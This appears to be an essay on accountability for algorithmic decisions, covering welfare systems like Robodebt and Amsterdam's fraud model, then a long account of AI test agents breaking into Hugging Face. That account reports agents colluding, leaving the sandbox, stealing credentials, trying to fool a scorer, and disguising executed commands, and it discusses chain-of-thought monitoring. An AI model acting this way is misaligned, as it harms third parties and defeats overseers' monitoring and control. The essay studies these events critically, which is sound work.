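The citizens' juries' preference for accuracy over explanation in medicine seems to count against this. Lazar replies that medicine is unusual because trials can show that a treatment works, and patients have reason to trust their doctors, who want the same thing they do. A welfare department and a person it suspects of fraud have different aims, and no trial can show who would have cheated.

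Another objection is that people could game a system once they knew how it worked. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a model that picks benefit claims for review, and IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* reports that the department wants to keep some of the criteria confidential for this kind of reason. Lazar accepts that secrecy is sometimes justified, but he thinks the public's representatives can then hear the explanation in private, as a parliamentary committee might hear a military explain its targeting. The department could show its criteria to a committee of MPs without publishing them.

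His argument is hardest on the individual here. A committee could learn that Robodebt averaged incomes and condemn it, but it wouldn't learn that a particular woman had been out of work for the 13 fortnights in question. She knows that, but she can use it only if somebody tells her what the system assumed about her. Representatives may also fail her, because welfare recipients are a minority and voters often suspect them of cheating. The Senate committee understood enough about Robodebt in 2017 to recommend a halt, but the debts went on until individual claimants took their own cases to court. If explanations had gone only to representatives, the public might also have waited longer for its answer.

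Lazar says explanations are also owed to the people a decision affects, and he describes Kate Vredenburgh's defence of an individual right to explanation as complementary to his own. But when secrecy and explanation conflict, he is willing to let the individual go without an explanation. That seems acceptable for the exact weights in a fraud model. It is much harder to defend for the facts about a person's own case, because telling a woman that the system calculated her earnings as A$1,000 a fortnight doesn't teach anyone how to cheat. The right that CK relied on in Europe covers those facts, and Lazar's duty covers whether the agency should use such a rule at all, a question the woman couldn't have raised alone.

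### Judging a system by its results

Amsterdam found its model's bias by counting outcomes. Doshi-Velez and colleagues call this empirical evidence, one of two alternatives to explanation that they discuss. If an automatic landing system has fewer accidents than human pilots, there is a good case for using it, even if nobody can explain a particular landing. Some discrimination, like Smart Check's, shows up only in totals.

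The other alternative is a theoretical guarantee, a proof that a system will always behave in a certain way. People trust encryption because of such proofs and don't need an explanation of each message. Doshi-Velez and colleagues think that guarantees are the best option where possible, but that most real problems are too messy to state precisely enough for a proof.

A programmer could have checked part of Robodebt against the rule "if a person reported her true earnings in every fortnight, her debt is zero". Averaging breaks this rule because it gives a debt to the woman with 13 fortnights of work, even though she reported her true earnings. A guarantee that the program obeys the rule would not help if the earnings records were wrong, and nobody can write a similar rule for "this application deserves an investigation".

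Checking a random sample of debts would also have exposed Robodebt. An auditor could have picked 200, obtained the payslips and counted how many of the debts were real, without knowing anything about income averaging. That would have been slower than reading the rule, but it would work equally well on a system that nobody can read.

Outcome tests have limits of their own, and Amsterdam ran into several:

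- A test covers only the groups that somebody thinks to compare. The city didn't look at parents, and de Zwart warned that a model could be fair to migrants on average and still be unfair to migrant women.
- The testers need to know people's nationality and sex, even if the model must not use them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues want the law to allow such data for testing and forbid any other use of it.
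- The results depend on who decides that a flag was wrong. In Amsterdam that was a human investigator, and the city admitted that such labels were open to interpretation.
- Outsiders may have to trust the figures. Privacy law kept Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so it sent its tests to the city, which ran them and returned the totals.

In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that people can only really establish discrimination after it has happened. Amsterdam partly avoided this problem by running its first test without consequences for applicants. The test caught a serious bias before it did any harm, but the corrected model then behaved differently on live applications.

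An applicant also can't learn from a total whether the model treated her wrongly. If it wrongly flags 137 in every 1,000 Dutch applicants, she may or may not be one of them. Doshi-Velez and colleagues accept that statistics can't be used to assign blame for a particular decision, but they note that US law sometimes uses them to get an explanation. In jury selection, employment and housing, a decision-maker may have to explain itself if figures show that its process disproportionately excludes people of one race or sex. An applicant could rarely produce such figures on her own, but a city that has to publish its error rates would produce them for her.

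## The Hugging Face break-in and the reading of the agents' reasoning

Counting a system's mistakes can show that something is wrong with it, but usually not why. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. An agent is a language model that works through a task by itself, using tools such as a command line. The agents had written chains of thought as they worked and sent each other tens of thousands of messages, so investigators could look there for the reasons behind their actions.

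### The break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw and bring back a code, called the flag, as proof. The test's designers unintentionally included some impossible tasks, where the flaw doesn't let anyone in.

The agents were meant to work separately and without internet access. Some with impossible tasks began leaving notes for each other in a shared store of software. Within hours they had found a way to work out the flag for any task. But they had concluded from a paper about ExploitGym that an automatic scorer would also check how they got the flag. They tried to find out how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, and their search led them to Hugging Face. OpenAI wasn't using any such check, so the agents could have handed in their flags and passed.

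Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, estimate that about 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack. They attribute about 95% of the agents to an internal research model and 5% to GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, both of which study AI safety. OpenAI says in its technical report that the agents ran code on Hugging Face's live systems, took credentials and copied four private collections of code.

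| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alarm, and staff trace it to an ExploitGym run but let the run continue |
| 5–7 July | OpenAI finds that agents have taken control of the shared store, rebuilds it and restarts its tests |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which shuts them out on the 13th |
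| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects the break-in with its own agents and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI and the outside investigators publish their reports |

### Reading 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI gave the outside investigators a copy of the message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each containing one agent's actions and its raw chain of thought. It had picked the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion, which could make the agents look more intent on the attack than they were. After the investigators pointed out gaps in their data, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a larger set, which it had found by searching for any agent that used the board.

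To test how complete their transcripts were, they picked 100 of the board's messages at random and looked for the agents that had written them. They concluded that the transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the board's traffic, though container resets and other faults had removed small parts of many transcripts.

The investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. Even if the transcripts averaged only one million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute without a break would need about seven years to read them all. So the investigators had copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack, do most of the reading.

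Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which the investigators could only spot-check. It left a large amount of data out of an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. It also tended to adopt the agents' point of view. For example, one agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless-sounding label, and Sol's summary didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked another copy of Sol to review the case, it replied that the first summary might have overstated the problem, because the other agents had approved the plan.

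Wijk and colleagues didn't catch Sol lying, but they can't rule it out. They say they are less confident about this incident than about simpler ones that people can investigate by hand. They also say they couldn't have done the work in the time they had without AI help, which is surely right. The chains of thought were in something like English, but there were too many for any person to read.

### What the agents were after

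Sol sorted 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour by the reasons in their chains of thought. An agent could have more than one reason.

| Reason | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning about the scorer or getting access to it | 97 |
| Finding solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Getting credentials or computers for the group to share | 66 |
| Looking around for anything useful | 44 |
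| Helping other agents | 21 |

Sol classified about 60 of the agents as motivated mainly by the scorer and about 30 as motivated mainly by solutions or records. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mainly wanted to understand the scorer, not to steal answers. The researchers didn't have time to check Sol's classifications in detail, and they warn that the two motives were often hard to tell apart, since a record of another attempt might also reveal how the scorer worked.

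In OpenAI's account, however, the agents were looking for solutions online and tried to steal them from Hugging Face. If the agents wanted answers, OpenAI could make such attacks less likely by keeping answers out of reach, but that wouldn't have helped much if they wanted to understand the scorer.

The investigators' version fits the events better. The agents could work out their flags from the first night, and many had concluded that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so a stolen answer would have been of little use to most of them.

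An agent's stated reason isn't proof of its motive, since models often leave out what influenced them. Here, though, the agents' behaviour supports what they wrote. Before the attack, they had spent days on other schemes to learn about the scorer or trick it, and some had knowingly ruined their own chances on the test to get information for the rest. One of the main organisers seemed to lose interest in Hugging Face when other agents found no connection between its systems and the test. (Its transcript ends soon afterwards, so it may simply have run out of time.)

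The transcripts also show that agents often recognised that they were going beyond their task. One wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue". A few held back. One refused to take part, and another vetoed a plan to email a researcher for access to data because it considered this manipulative. A search of all the transcripts found that between three and six agents had considered alerting a human, but none did.

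If an employee had written these notes, a prosecutor could use them to show intent. Nobody can usefully punish an agent, so the notes matter mostly as evidence of how OpenAI trained it. OpenAI reviewed the reasoning from millions of training and test runs and found that cheating had increased during the training that produced the main model. That training had sometimes rewarded cheating. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It gained access to the original, copied it and earned the reward.

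This is probably how the chains of thought helped accountability most, because it shifted attention from rogue agents to a company that had unintentionally taught its model to get around obstacles. But the finding comes from OpenAI alone, because its agreement with the outside investigators didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training.

### A record the agents tried to falsify

Many of the agents worked on ways to falsify the record of their actions because they expected the scorer to read it. They succeeded on a small scale. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, an agent appears to run one command while actually running another. Wijk and colleagues found only short, obvious tests of this trick, but they can't rule out subtler uses.

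OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. This seems to conflict with the 96 transcripts, unless those logs are different from the ones OpenAI gave the investigators. Wijk and colleagues hadn't seen OpenAI's report before publication, so they couldn't comment on the discrepancy.

The agents showed much less interest in changing their chains of thought, although these described the cheating openly. One agent wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" The investigators aren't sure why the agents ignored the risk that someone would read them, but suggest this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training models on the contents of their chains of thought, so the models haven't learned to take into account who might read them.

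If that is right, the chains of thought were good evidence partly because the agents wrote them as if they wouldn't count. This may not last, because future models will probably have public accounts of this investigation in their training data and may learn from them that people read chains of thought after an incident.

### Would monitoring have stopped it?

OpenAI already monitored chains of thought, but mainly when its staff used models for coding, not in research tests like this one. It says that if its current system had been running, it would have caught the early activity and alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. Davies and Bearman say only that this is "likely", and add that such a safeguard works only while a model's reasoning can still be monitored, which GPT-6 Astra has made less certain.

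The claim is plausible, given how openly the agents wrote about cheating. But OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, when it knew what to look for, and OpenAI gives no false-alarm rate with the claim. Küsters objects in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that spotting misbehaviour in one transcript is different from raising a useful alarm across millions. OpenAI offers better evidence for another safeguard, a second model that reviews risky actions before an agent carries them out. It ran this model on records of the incident and reports that, in preliminary tests, the model would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record.

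More alarms might not have been enough, because OpenAI had already received some. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* report that a monitoring tool raised one on 27 June, two weeks before the attack. The staff on call worked out that agents were using the shared store as a message board, but advised that there was no need to stop the test.

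So the more important change may be a new rule for staff. If they receive a severe alert and can't establish within 30 minutes that it is false, OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity. It is also building a way to stop a test automatically if nobody responds. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company is also watching agents' tools and actions more closely, which should help even when their reasoning is hard to read.

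### Who had to answer, and to whom

In Bovens's terms, OpenAI was the actor, and several forums questioned it. The first was Hugging Face, which had published news of the break-in before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved. Hugging Face also had its own evidence, including the address of OpenAI's software store, so it might have found out about OpenAI's involvement even if OpenAI had kept quiet.

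OpenAI may not have had any legal duty to explain itself to the public. Küsters argues that the reporting duties in the EU's AI Act probably don't apply, because the Act exempts testing before a product reaches the market. The main European law on AI may therefore not cover what he considers the most serious AI security incident so far.

OpenAI invited the outside investigators and agreed the terms with them:

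- They could examine the period from 26 June to 13 July. This left out the warning signs in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.
- They could answer seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had asked them to add. They couldn't assess OpenAI's safeguards, its internal investigation or its planned repairs.
- OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. It allowed them to quote 30 extracts from the raw chains of thought and made them paraphrase the rest.

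OpenAI let the investigators question nine of its researchers and gave them free use of its models, worth about $400,000, but didn't otherwise pay them. The investigators say that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

They also admit that they worried about discouraging other companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their findings and deserve credit for disclosing this. But an investigator who depends on a company's goodwill for the next invitation has a reason to be lenient. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had itself called in July for companies to log such incidents and have the worst ones investigated, ideally by independent researchers.

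The agreement also meant that the investigators studied the agents, although people made many of the decisions that mattered. The agents left enormous transcripts of their reasoning, but OpenAI's report gives only one sentence to the decision of 27 June to let the test continue, and no reason for it. The report also says that the leaders in charge of incident response didn't know about the message board in early July, although on-call staff had identified it in June. It doesn't explain why the news didn't reach them, and it identifies the people involved only by their roles. In the Robodebt case, it took a Royal Commission to get answers of that kind.

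Journalists could ask about some of this but had to accept the answers they got. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune (2026) in July that the company had named two of the models involved but had said only that "a combination" was involved. A month later, OpenAI's report said there were two. The outside investigators think a small part of the activity could have come from other models.

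In September, Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into the break-in, according to Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach*. Later that month, an official at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, confirmed a wider investigation of AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios reports that the FTC investigation began before OpenAI disclosed the incident, so it shouldn't count as a result of the disclosure. Hawley and the FTC could press OpenAI on what the outside investigators had agreed not to examine, such as its safeguards and its staff's decisions.

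### What the reasoning led to

Most of the immediate consequences didn't depend on anyone reading a chain of thought.

| Consequence | What led to it |
|---|---|
| Hugging Face shut the agents out | Hugging Face's own response to the attack |
| OpenAI identified its agents as the attackers | A security alarm, and stolen credentials that matched Hugging Face's records |
| OpenAI ended the test and shut down the main model | The same investigation |
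| OpenAI changed its training and extended its monitoring | Largely its review of chains of thought |
| The Senate opened an inquiry | Public disclosure of the break-in |

OpenAI stopped ExploitGym within hours of the alarm on 19 July, and by 25 July it had halted all training and use of the main model and others derived from it. In August it announced a two-week pause in some of the training that prepares models for release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. These pauses delayed the company's work, but it imposed them on itself and decided when to end them.

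OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and promised to use much more computing power to monitor chains of thought. In September, Press Trust of India reported that another agent had got past internet restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and said it would pause all other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. It acted faster than it had the first time, but the new precautions hadn't prevented another escape.

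### What a citizen could check

A lay citizen can read both reports and notice, without understanding hacking, that they disagree about the agents' motive and about whether agents altered the records. She can also compare OpenAI's dates with Hugging Face's. Hugging Face was the victim and had no obvious reason to protect OpenAI, so its agreement on when it shut the agents out is some evidence that OpenAI's date is correct.

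The agents' own words would help her less. The first message on the main board read "zzHELP_PHASEONE_ARV010841_NO_CONSUMER_SEEK_IDEA". She could guess that this was a request for help, but not that it meant the agent's assigned flaw had led nowhere. Even the investigators struggled to interpret many passages without a lot of context, and they marked some of their paraphrases as uncertain.

She would have to take the rest on trust. The investigators relied on OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened between 26 June and 6 July, a period from which they saw only one transcript. Their test with 100 messages did check whether transcripts were missing, but they ran it on a copy of the board from OpenAI. OpenAI had made that copy after agents gained the ability to edit the board. The investigators think it unlikely, but possible, that agents had changed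 it.

Citizens have even less evidence for judging OpenAI's claims that its new monitoring would have worked and that the research model was never meant for release. Another organisation could test the monitoring claim by running the monitor on the old transcripts, mixed with harmless ones, and counting the misses and false alarms. To check whether the model was ever meant for release, or to find out why staff let the test continue in June, somebody would have to read the company's internal messages and question the people who wrote them.
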